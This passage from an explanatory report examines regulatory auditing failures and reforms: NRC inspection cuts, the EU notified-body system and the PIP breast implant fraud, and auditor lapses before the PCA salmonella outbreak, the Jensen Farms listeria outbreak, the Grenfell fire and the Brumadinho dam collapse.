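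Outside critics worry more about independence. The executive order lets the White House budget office review reactor safety rules, which the NRC previously issued on its own authority. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Nilsen that Trump's orders had essentially broken the NRC's independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the risk with Fukushima. Lyman (2026) also criticizes the agency's approach to security in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen was less alarmed and did not expect another major accident, given the industry's focus on safety. But the employee thought inspectors would miss things, and noted that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had not.

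### More reliance on owners and INPO

The NRC also raised the threshold at which a fault counts as more than minor. Owners must still correct smaller faults, but these will generally appear only in the owners' internal records. In *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver expected fewer green findings in public reports as a result, but thought oversight would be no less effective. Crowell cited a dissenting view among the staff that dropping the problem-handling inspection at the same time would let small problems grow unnoticed. The commissioners kept a version of that inspection, partly because of this concern and partly because Wright, in *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, wanted people from outside the site to take a fresh look.

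None of these votes formally transferred inspections to INPO, but Marzano wrote that the changes together meant relying more on owners to find and correct their own faults. He asked for a review of the NRC's agreement with INPO, which the commissioners scheduled to follow a broader assessment of the cuts, due in December 2028. Nieh has defended the reductions by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He was a vice-president of a nuclear utility and had been on loan to INPO for more than a year when the Senate confirmed him, according to Nuclear Engineering International. With that experience he may judge INPO's work better than most outsiders could, but few people outside the industry can check his judgement. Crowell insisted that INPO should complement the NRC's inspections, not replace them.

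On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) also proposed new rules for licensing, safety oversight and plant siting, and two weeks later it proposed looser requirements on radiation exposure. In a letter of 18 September on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Nieh was asked whether anyone had evaluated the combined effect of so many revisions on safety.

The latest change narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that has reviewed the NRC's safety decisions since 1957. A rule published on 17 November 2026 limits the committee mainly to reviews that the law requires and to new or noteworthy safety issues, so it will no longer automatically review applications to extend a plant's licence. The committee's chairman supported the rule, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments (The Vanguard USA's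 *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)).

The commissioners reserved the right to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Restoring them would require enough experienced inspectors, but the NRC plans to train regional inspectors for licensing work as its priorities shift. The White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 of the agency's jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had already lost its most senior and experienced people, and that interns and fellows would replace them.

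## Medical devices in Europe since 1993 and the notified bodies

To sell a pacemaker or an artificial hip in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body rather than approval from a government agency. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess such products. Most are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. National authorities supervise these bodies and can take dangerous devices off the market, but they do not normally examine a device before patients receive it.

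The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 set up this system for most devices. Its purpose was partly commercial, since one certificate valid in every member state replaced separate national approvals.

### From risk class to CE mark

Riskier devices get more outside checking. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists four classes: I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). Makers of class I devices, such as sticking plasters, can normally declare compliance themselves, while makers of class III devices, such as hip implants, face the most thorough check.

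The hip maker assembles a design file with the drawings, materials, test results and clinical evidence. It also sets up a quality system, with written procedures for buying materials, making and testing the implants, and handling complaints. It then signs a contract with any notified body in the EU whose designation covers hips. Auditors from that body visit the factory to check whether staff follow the procedures, while specialists review the design file. For devices in the middle risk classes, they generally review only a sample of a manufacturer's files. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then sign a declaration that the product meets the law, put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. The notified body returns for surveillance audits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

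This arrangement gives manufacturers ample opportunity for auditor shopping, because a certificate from the most lenient notified body has the same legal force as one from the strictest. A number beside the CE mark identifies the notified body, but few surgeons, and presumably even fewer patients, would know which numbers belong to lenient bodies.

The 1993 directive also left notified bodies considerable discretion over surveillance. They had to inspect periodically and could visit unannounced or ask for tests, but the directive did not require them to do either routinely.

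### The silicone in PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants at La Seyne-sur-Mer in southern France. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. PIP's documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil. But from about 2001, the company filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone, which nobody had approved for use in the body.

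TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff had hidden the unapproved material and the related paperwork before the auditors came, so the factory they saw matched its documents. During those ten years TÜV did not have the implants tested or examine PIP's business records.

PIP bought far too little of the approved NuSil gel for the number of implants it sold. An auditor could have found the mismatch from records alone. For example, a company that makes 10,000 implants with 0.3 litres of gel in each needs about 3,000 litres. If its invoices show only 500 litres of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else. PIP might have forged its invoices had it expected this check, but an auditor could have compared them with the supplier's copies.

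Surgeons eventually reported an unusual number of ruptures. Inspectors from the French device regulator went to the factory in March 2010, found the industrial silicone, and stopped sales. PIP soon collapsed. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in some 65 countries had its implants, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. A British expert group under Bruce Keogh reported in 2012 that the implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands. The group found no evidence that the gel was toxic or caused long-term illness, though many women still had surgery to remove the implants. A Marseille court convicted Mas of fraud in December 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

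### What TÜV Rheinland owed the patients

Because the manufacturer was insolvent, many women sought compensation from its auditor, TÜV Rheinland. The manufacturer had appointed TÜV Rheinland, as Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) points out. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from the auditor. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim, and in April 2015 the country's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required of a notified body, according to the law firm CMS.

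On 16 February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to act on it, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports. The court also held that the notified body's role is meant to protect the people who end up with the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages, as *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) notes.

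The duty to act on evidence demands little of an auditor who never opens the accounts, because such an auditor will rarely come across evidence of a fraud that shows up there. Some warnings did exist outside the accounts. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent PIP a warning letter after an inspection found serious faults in how the factory made saline-filled implants. The letter concerned a different product and came before PIP switched most of its production to industrial silicone, so it did not reveal the later fraud, but it might have made a careful auditor less trusting.

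National courts reached different results. The German Federal Court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, although in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France the litigation changed direction several times:

- November 2013: the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to distributors and to more than a thousand women.
- July 2015: the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment.
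- January 2017: the Toulon court, in a second case, ordered TÜV to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women, or €3,000 each.
- October 2018: France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the 2015 judgment and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris.
- May 2021: the Paris court found TÜV negligent. Arguments over which women could claim, and how much, continued afterwards.

The French findings of negligence are consistent with the EU court's ruling, which left liability to national law and required notified bodies to respond to signs of trouble. The French courts went further than most courts have gone against classification societies. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too, which is true. Whether that excuses an auditor depends on what one thinks the audit is for. If it is meant to help an honest manufacturer avoid mistakes, TÜV did roughly what the directive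 asked. But patients could reasonably have thought it was also meant to catch a dishonest one.

### A fictitious hip implant

The PIP case shows how a manufacturer could deceive a notified body. In 2012 the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested what notified bodies would accept from a manufacturer that disclosed the problem. Their reporters invented a metal-on-metal hip, the Changi TMH, based on a real implant that its maker had recalled worldwide. Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices* reports that they presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. The file disclosed that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, yet the hip passed as acceptable.

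The reporters searched well beyond Europe. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in a Seoul office block with an organisation that offered to certify products for European patients.

The reporters approached fewer than a fifth of the 78 notified bodies that existed at the time, and offering a quotation is not the same as approving a product. The test therefore gives no useful estimate of how many notified bodies were lax. Patient safety, though, depends less on the average notified body than on the weakest, because a manufacturer with a bad hip implant needs only one certificate. The result is also worse in one respect than what happened at PIP, because nobody hid the toxic metal from the reviewers. They had the information and judged it badly, so a surprise visit to the factory would not have helped.

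The United States gives private reviewers a smaller role. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) contrasts the EU with the American system, in which the FDA assesses whether a company may market a device. Under a 1997 law, makers of certain low- and moderate-risk devices may hire an FDA-accredited reviewer to assess whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The reviewer still depends on a paying client, but it only sends a recommendation to the FDA, which makes the decision. High-risk devices are outside the scheme, so a private reviewer could not have cleared a silicone breast implant.

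### Joint assessments, surprise visits and the 2017 regulation

Before the PIP scandal, each member state designated and supervised its own notified bodies. A state had some reason to be lenient, since a strict authority could drive business to notified bodies in other countries. In 2013 the European Commission made joint assessments compulsory, in which experts from the Commission and other member states took part when a national authority assessed a notified body. Several notified bodies lost their designation, gave it up or had to restrict their work.

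The Commission also issued a recommendation in September 2013 that closely addressed PIP's methods. It advised notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, test samples, and compare the quantity of important materials with that of finished products. The recommendation was not binding, however. When the EU court ruled in 2017 that the directive imposed no general duty to make such visits, Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether notified bodies still had to make them.

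The EU settled the matter in Regulation 2017/745, which it adopted on 5 April 2017, seven weeks after the judgment. The European Parliament (2024) later described it as a response to several scandals over dangerous devices. These provisions bear most directly on the notified bodies:

- The notified body must audit each manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.
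- For class III devices, surveillance must include a check that the manufacturer uses the approved materials and, where appropriate, that the quantities it bought or made match its output. This is the comparison that would have exposed PIP.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. It must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that a notified body refused.
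- As a general rule, the same person may not lead the audits of a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- Independent expert panels give opinions on how notified bodies have judged the clinical evidence for certain high-risk devices.
- Manufacturers need stronger clinical evidence, including for devices that have been on sale for years.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body. The regulation makes it harder to hide a rejection from the next notified body, but it does not stop a manufacturer from choosing a lenient one first. It also allows five years between surprise visits, whereas the 2013 recommendation suggested three.

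### Fewer notified bodies and a long queue

Every notified body had to apply again under the new regulation and pass a joint assessment. By 2020 only 18 had done so, compared with 78 available under the old rules in 2012. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified bodies' association Team-NB, shows the number rising to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. By December 2025 it was 51, according to the European Commission, with another 19 designations under the separate regulation on diagnostic tests. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *20th NB survey* (2026) counted 53 organisations in total, so most of the 19 hold both designations.

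These counts are a rough guide to capacity, because a new notified body with only a dozen reviewers does little to shorten the queue. Of the association's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

The queue was long because the regulation applied to devices already on sale as well as to new ones. By the end of February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications, and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and refused 650 applications, according to ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. More than 15,000 other applications were still waiting or had been withdrawn by the manufacturer.

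The EU responded by moving its deadlines. Because of the pandemic, it delayed the regulation's start by a year, from May 2020 to May 2021. Devices with old certificates could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. In 2023 the EU extended that period to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate in time. Diagnostic tests have until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029. Some implants can therefore remain on sale with a certificate issued under the old rules for more than ten years after the EU adopted the regulation. Notified bodies must keep auditing the manufacturers in the meantime, but the extension postpones the new review of the devices' clinical evidence.

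### A shortage of auditors or pressure from industry

There is good evidence that the delays arose because the EU lacked the auditors to apply its own law, though manufacturers may also have used the queue to weaken rules they disliked. The European Commission acknowledges that having very few notified bodies when the regulation took effect created bottlenecks. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60 per cent of notified bodies typically took 13 to 18 months to assess a quality system and product together, and another 29 per cent took 19 to 24 months. Strict deadlines would have removed useful devices from hospitals as well as bad ones.

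Certificate numbers also suggest that the system is working at a steady limit. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the total doubled in 2024, from 5,727 to 11,292, but grew by only 45 per cent in 2025, to 16,453. The number of new certificates was similar in both years, at about 5,600 in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025. ECA Academy's *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* counts 25,978 applications to the association's members under the device regulation by the end of 2025, and 17,260 certificates, slightly more than the RAPS figure. The gap between applications and certificates is therefore at least 8,700. At 5,200 certificates a year and with no new applications, clearing it would take until about autumn 2027, just before the first deadline.

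But auditors cannot account for all of the wait. In the survey that IPN describes, an application spent 58 per cent of its time with the manufacturer and 42 per cent with the notified body. The most common reason for a refusal was an incomplete application (39 per cent), followed by an application to a notified body whose designation did not cover the product (26 per cent). The notified bodies supplied these figures and have an interest in blaming their clients, but the European Commission also lists poorly prepared manufacturers among the causes. Repeated deadline extensions may have added to the delay, because companies that expect another extension have less reason to hurry.

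Industry also applied pressure. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), a 2023 white paper by industry associations called for changes to the requirement to renew certificates every five years. When the European Commission asked for evidence in autumn 2025, companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 responses, and consumer organisations sent one. Others complained as well. Five political groups put forward the European Parliament's resolution of October 2024, which asked for an urgent revision and cited notified bodies and healthcare providers as well as manufacturers.

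The shortage seems to explain the extended deadlines fairly well. It explains permanent changes to the rules less well, since some of them would not save auditors any time.

### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

The European Commission proposed those permanent changes on 16 December 2025. The evaluation behind them found that the regulations were making devices safer and the system more transparent, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of medical device companies had reduced their product range.

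| Subject | Present rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of certificates | Five years at most, then renewal | No fixed limit; periodic reviews in proportion to risk |
| Surveillance audits | At least once a year | Once every two years |
| Remote audits | Exceptional | Routine use allowed |
| Reports of certain less serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 30 days |

The rows on audits follow the summary in Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR Reform Proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026) adds that the longer interval would apply where justifiable, and that notified bodies would review fewer design files. Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* says that a notified body could still limit a certificate's validity for a good reason, such as missing clinical data. The proposal would also move some devices into lower risk classes and reduce notified bodies'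 role in classes IIa and IIb.

Ending renewals would free auditors to deal with the queue, which matters more each year as the first certificates under the regulation reach their five-year limit. But a device with an expiring certificate leaves the market unless the manufacturer shows that it still complies. With no end date, the device would stay on the market until the notified body found grounds to restrict it, which would mean acting against a paying client. The periodic reviews are meant to fill this gap, but Baker McKenzie notes that how often they happen and what they cover has yet to be decided.

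Less frequent audits are not clearly worse. TÜV visited PIP eight times in ten years without finding the fraud, and eight more visits of the same kind would probably have missed it too. One surprise visit every two years, with a check of the purchase records, could find more than an announced visit every year. Routine remote audits are harder to defend because they need an appointment and the factory staff decide where to point the camera.

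Other parts of the proposal, such as the longer time for reporting incidents and looser qualifications for the person responsible for compliance inside the company, help manufacturers without easing the shortage. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the Commission also wants to set maximum times for assessments. These limits could make a slow notified body work faster, but they could also lead an understaffed one to skim the file, the same risk that speed targets created at the Federal Aviation Administration.

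In exchange, the proposal would tighten supervision of the notified bodies by involving experts from the European Commission and other member states in regular monitoring as well as designation. The Commission expects the package to save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment, where it would usually have weighed those savings against faults that fewer checks might miss, because it considered one neither necessary nor appropriate for targeted simplification.

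National governments broadly support the plan. But the Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, records that several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Several also worried about the cost of the joint monitoring teams and about a plan to cut small manufacturers' fees, which could put smaller notified bodies in financial difficulty. Some questioned whether the Commission should set the fees at all. Fixed fees would stop notified bodies from competing on price, though the bodies could still compete by being lenient.

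Oliver Schenk, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, published a draft report with more than 130 amendments on 1 July 2026. Some would simplify the rules further and others would restore duties for manufacturers, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision*. The public health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments and audits, including those from other member states, before they ask for new documents. This would spare manufacturers some duplicated work, but one notified body could repeat another's mistake, much as the consultants at Oroville Dam repeated their predecessors' account of the rock. The committee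 also supports removing overlap between the device rules and the EU's AI Act for medical devices with AI.

The full Parliament expected to vote between 14 and 17 December 2026 and could then negotiate with the member states. Until the two sides agree on a text, the five-year limit and the yearly audit remain in force.

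## Favourable audits before disasters in food, mining and building

Auditors and certifiers approved a peanut plant, a melon farm, the cladding on a London tower and a Brazilian mine dam before each caused deaths. Public inquiries, congressional hearings and prosecutors later exposed details that auditors and their clients usually keep private. The auditors missed, ignored or accepted the danger for different reasons.

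### The Peanut Corporation of America

American law did not require food plants to undergo private audits, but many large buyers did. Kellogg required a yearly audit of the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) plant in Blakely, Georgia. PCA chose and paid the auditor, AIB International, formerly the American Institute of Baking.

CorpWatch's *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*, a repost of a New York Times investigation, describes AIB's March 2008 audit of a PCA plant. PCA knew in advance that the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He asked for more time, but PCA agreed to pay for it only at future audits. He specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts were prone to salmonella. He confirmed that PCA had a system for testing its products but did not ask for the salmonella results. He rated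 the plant "superior" and, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering, gave it 910 out of 1,000.

Peanut Corporation of America's products had tested positive for salmonella 12 times since June 2007, according to an opening statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Salmonella Outbreak* (2009). The auditing firm AIB gave advance notice of a later inspection too. *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (2009) quotes a December 2008 e-mail in which the auditor told the plant manager, "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor," and added that they needed to get the plant ready. The plant again received a "superior" rating.

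By then the outbreak had begun. Officials linked it to nine deaths and, by mid-March 2009, at least 691 confirmed illnesses. Because most cases of food poisoning go unreported, they estimated that about 22,500 people had fallen ill. PCA went bankrupt, and in 2015 a court sentenced its president, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

Nestlé's own auditors had visited PCA's Georgia plant in 2002 and found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella. They found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé rejected PCA as a supplier. Nestlé stood to lose if it bought contaminated peanuts, which gave its auditors a reason to be strict. But they visited years before AIB's audit, so the comparison does not show what they would have found in 2008.

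Other evidence suggests that changing who paid for audits would not have been enough. In April 2008 another firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, scored the Georgia plant 91 out of 100. The insurer AIG paid for that audit and then sold PCA recall insurance, so AIG had its own money at risk. Georgia's state inspectors, who had no commercial tie to PCA, did not test for salmonella either.

AIB's president said that its inspections were reliable and tough regardless of who paid for them, and that its auditors earned a salary, not commission. *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that Kellogg's chief executive asked how a buyer could manage a supplier willing to put consumers at risk. PCA might have hidden the test results from an auditor who asked for them. Workers at the plant also cited the favourable audit reports when journalists asked why they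 had not pursued their own concerns.

### Jensen Farms

In the summer of 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium especially dangerous to old people and pregnant women. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012) gives the final count as 147 people ill and 33 dead in 28 states.

The farm chose Primus Labs from a large retailer's list of about ten acceptable auditors, and Primus subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety. On 25 July 2011 the subcontractor's auditor spent about four hours at the packing plant and gave it 96 per cent, another "superior" rating. The owners again knew about the audit in advance. A representative of the farm's distributor had visited shortly beforehand and advised them on how to prepare.

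The auditor noted one of the main dangers on the front page of his report, that the farm was washing its melons without chlorine or any other antimicrobial, but he took no points off for it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) explains that Primus deducted points only for breaches of regulations, and that FDA guidance called for an antimicrobial but no regulation required one. The subcontractor's president, Jerry Walzel, told investigators that "guidelines are opinions" and regulations are law.

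The farm had used chlorine the year before, when it scored 95 per cent. The owners said that Walzel, who did that audit and had also worked for them as a consultant, then suggested replacing the machine that cooled the melons because its recirculating water could spread contamination. They bought used potato-processing equipment, which proved hard to clean, and stopped chlorinating the water. The FDA identified both changes as probable causes of the outbreak. Walzel said he could not remember whether he had given advice.

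The FDA's own visit on 10 September was unannounced and included laboratory tests, which found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the plant. The inspectors knew what to look for because people had already fallen ill, but an auditor who took no samples could not have found the bacteria. After the outbreak, buyers began requiring auditors to take swabs. The two owners pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation.

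### What the 2011 food safety law covers

Congress had already legislated on food auditors when the melon outbreak began. The Food Safety Modernization Act of January 2011 told the FDA to set up an accreditation system, and the agency issued the detailed rule in November 2015. eCFR's *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies To Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2015) sets out several conditions that would have mattered at PCA or Jensen Farms:

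- The site visit must be unannounced, at any time within a 30-day period for which the plant has supplied its operating schedule. The auditor may schedule the review of records.
- The auditor may check whether a repair has worked but may not advise the plant on what to do.
- A person who has audited a plant normally cannot return for a certification audit within 13 months.
- The auditor must tell the FDA immediately about any condition that could cause a serious risk to public health.
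- The FDA receives the report of a certification audit within 45 days, even if the plant fails. The report must note any significant changes to the plant or its processes in the previous two years.
- The accreditation body must watch a sample of the auditors' work within a year of accrediting them and every two years after that.

But the scheme is voluntary and covers only foreign suppliers, so it would not have applied to a peanut plant in Georgia or a farm in Colorado. Under the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification*, importers can use the certificates to qualify for faster entry of their goods, and the FDA can demand one for a particular food in specific circumstances. The programme is still running, and in July 2026 the FDA (2026) set the programme's fees for the following year.

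*Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (CIDRAP News, 2012) notes that the FDA did not regulate domestic auditors, though observers expected the new standards for auditors of imported food to influence them. Auditors accredited under those standards certify compliance with laws and regulations, so they could still certify a farm with a hazard that only guidance covers. The Food Safety Modernization Act reduced this problem for melons by leading to binding safety rules for fresh produce in 2015.

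### The certificates behind Grenfell Tower's cladding

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside wall and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in Reynobond 55 PE, aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The panels' manufacturer, Arconic, had paid for a certificate that designers and builders could consult instead of investigating the product themselves.

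The public inquiry led by Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024. It found systematic dishonesty among the makers of the cladding and insulation, and also blamed the bodies that were supposed to check them.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier, issued the certificate for Arconic's Reynobond panels in 2008. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a wall or fold them into cassettes and hang them on rails, as was done at Grenfell Tower. In French tests in 2004, the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this and that the BBA's certificate failed to distinguish between the two. Arconic has denied selling an unsafe product and maintains that the panels were legal to sell in Britain.

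The BBA could have insisted on complete test data before renewing the certificate, so Arconic's concealment does not fully excuse it. The inquiry concluded that the manufacturers' deception succeeded largely because of the BBA's incompetence and "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers".

In May 2014, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, tested a wall containing Celotex insulation. The wall also contained fire-resisting boards, placed where they would help it to pass, and BRE's report did not mention them. The inquiry concluded that somebody at BRE had been complicit. Even an accurate report would have applied only to the wall that BRE tested, which had outer panels of fibre cement instead of polyethylene.

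Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors, also certified insulation products after accepting manufacturers' claims too readily. The national accreditation body, UKAS, was supposed to catch weak certifiers. The inquiry found that UKAS's assessments were not always rigorous and that it relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed.

In 2001 BRE tested cladding with a polyethylene core for the responsible government department, and the cladding burned violently. The department did not publish the result or tighten its guidance, which still let designers rely on a small-scale test of how flames spread over a panel's surface, even though that test showed little about the plastic inside.

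### British reforms since the fire

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator, and since October 2023 developers have needed its approval for work on high-rise residential buildings in England. They can no longer choose a private inspector to approve their plans for these buildings, which removes one opportunity for auditor shopping.

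In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, nine of them only in principle. In January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive into a separate body, as a step towards a single regulator for construction. New rules on evacuation plans for disabled residents took effect in April 2026.

The government was slower to reform product certification. A green paper of February 2025 proposed stronger supervision of testing bodies and certifiers, but this was still only a proposal when the separate building regulator began work. The inquiry had wanted the new construction regulator to certify products itself. Ministers refused, saying a regulator that issued certificates would have a conflict of interest when enforcing the rules. The objection is reasonable, since the regulator would have to admit its own mistake to withdraw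 a bad certificate. But under the government's approach manufacturers would still pay private certifiers, so the reform's success depends heavily on whether supervision is stricter than UKAS's was.

### The Brumadinho dam

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, stored waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho behind a dam 86 metres high. On 25 January 2019 the dam collapsed and mud buried the mine's canteen and offices, killing 270 people. The builders had raised the wall in stages, each resting partly on waste already deposited. Such waste can suddenly lose its strength when it is full of water and flow like a liquid, a process engineers call liquefaction.

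Brazil had tightened its rules after another mine dam collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people. Owners had to send the national mining agency regular declarations in which an engineer attested that the dam was stable. Without a positive declaration, the owner had to stop using the dam. Vale selected and paid the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company. The subsidiary signed positive declarations in June and September 2018.

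The declaration depended partly on a safety factor, the strength that resists a slide divided by the force that drives it. At 1.0 the two are equal and the slope is about to fail. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for the conditions relevant to liquefaction. Specialists Vale consulted had recommended at least 1.3. With a factor of 1.3, the dam would still stand if its true strength were 23 per cent below the estimate, but with 1.09 a shortfall of just over 8 per cent would bring it down. The Brazilian engineering standard left the minimum for this calculation to professional judgement. TÜV SÜD's engineers used 1.05, which they took from an academic paper.

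Investigators recovered internal e-mails that show the engineers' doubts. In May 2018 Makoto Namba of TÜV SÜD wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not reach a safety factor of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration in that case, and the mine would have to stop work. He expected Vale to corner them, as always, by asking whether they would sign if the dam did not pass. Namba later told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD would sign, and that he took the question as pressure, with the contract at risk.

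Prosecutors allege that the two companies colluded to hide the dam's condition. They say another consultancy, Potamos, had also calculated a low safety factor and insisted on 1.3, and that Vale then continued with TÜV SÜD instead. The companies deny responsibility. Vale says it relied on recognised specialists and had no information that a collapse was imminent. TÜV SÜD says its declarations complied with Brazilian law and standards, and that the owner was responsible for the dam.

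Some technical evidence supports part of Vale's defence. An expert panel commissioned by the company's lawyers reported in December 2019 that monitoring had shown no obvious sign of distress shortly before the collapse. But the panel also found that the dam was steep, poorly drained and made of material that could suddenly lose strength. A low safety factor is supposed to prompt action at such a dam before it visibly moves.

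In January 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. The case later moved to the federal courts. In March 2024 an appeals court removed Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, from the case, and prosecutors challenged that decision. The trial court scheduled hearings for witnesses and defendants from February 2026 to May 2027, after which a judge would decide whether to send the homicide charges to a jury. The allegations of collusion therefore remain unproven.

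Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle a US regulator's claim that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams. Victims' relatives and others have sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, arguing that the German parent company should answer for its subsidiary's declaration.

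Auditors became much less willing to sign after the collapse. At the next deadline, in March 2019, Vale could not obtain positive declarations for more than a dozen of its structures. Few of these dams can have deteriorated so much in six months. The police had briefly jailed Namba and a colleague, which gave other engineers a strong personal reason to refuse. Some may have been too cautious, but the change suggests that earlier declarations had depended on more than the condition of the dams. In 2019, the mining agency made 1.3 the compulsory minimum and ordered owners to phase out dams of this type.

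### Incentives, scope and competence

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether an auditor with nothing to gain from the client would have reached a different result. At Jensen Farms, such an auditor would probably have reached the same result under the same scoring rules. The auditor who visited in July 2011 saw that the wash water was untreated and wrote it down. The fault was mainly in the audit's scope, because the score did not take guidance into account and the audit did not include swabs.

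It is less clear whether incentives or incompetence explains the failure at Peanut Corporation of America. The auditor knew too little about peanuts and had too little time, and AIG's auditor and the state inspectors missed the danger even though different parties paid them. But incentives can also lead to incompetent audits. Food audits cost as little as $1,000, compared with about $8,000 for an FDA inspection, and many companies chose the cheapest. A supplier that needs only a certificate has little reason to pay for a second day of auditing or a specialist.

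The engineers at Brumadinho were competent enough to calculate the low factor and recognise what it meant. If the prosecutors are right, the main fault was the pressure to sign anyway. Because the standard set no threshold that ruled out 1.05, an independent engineer could also have accepted it, and engineers under any pressure could give way more easily.

Grenfell combined these faults with deception by manufacturers, as the French breast implant maker PIP had deceived its notified body. Paying the certifiers differently might have made them more demanding, but a small surface test would still have been unsuitable for a panel with a plastic core. Better tests would also have helped little if a certifier accepted incomplete results to keep its customers.

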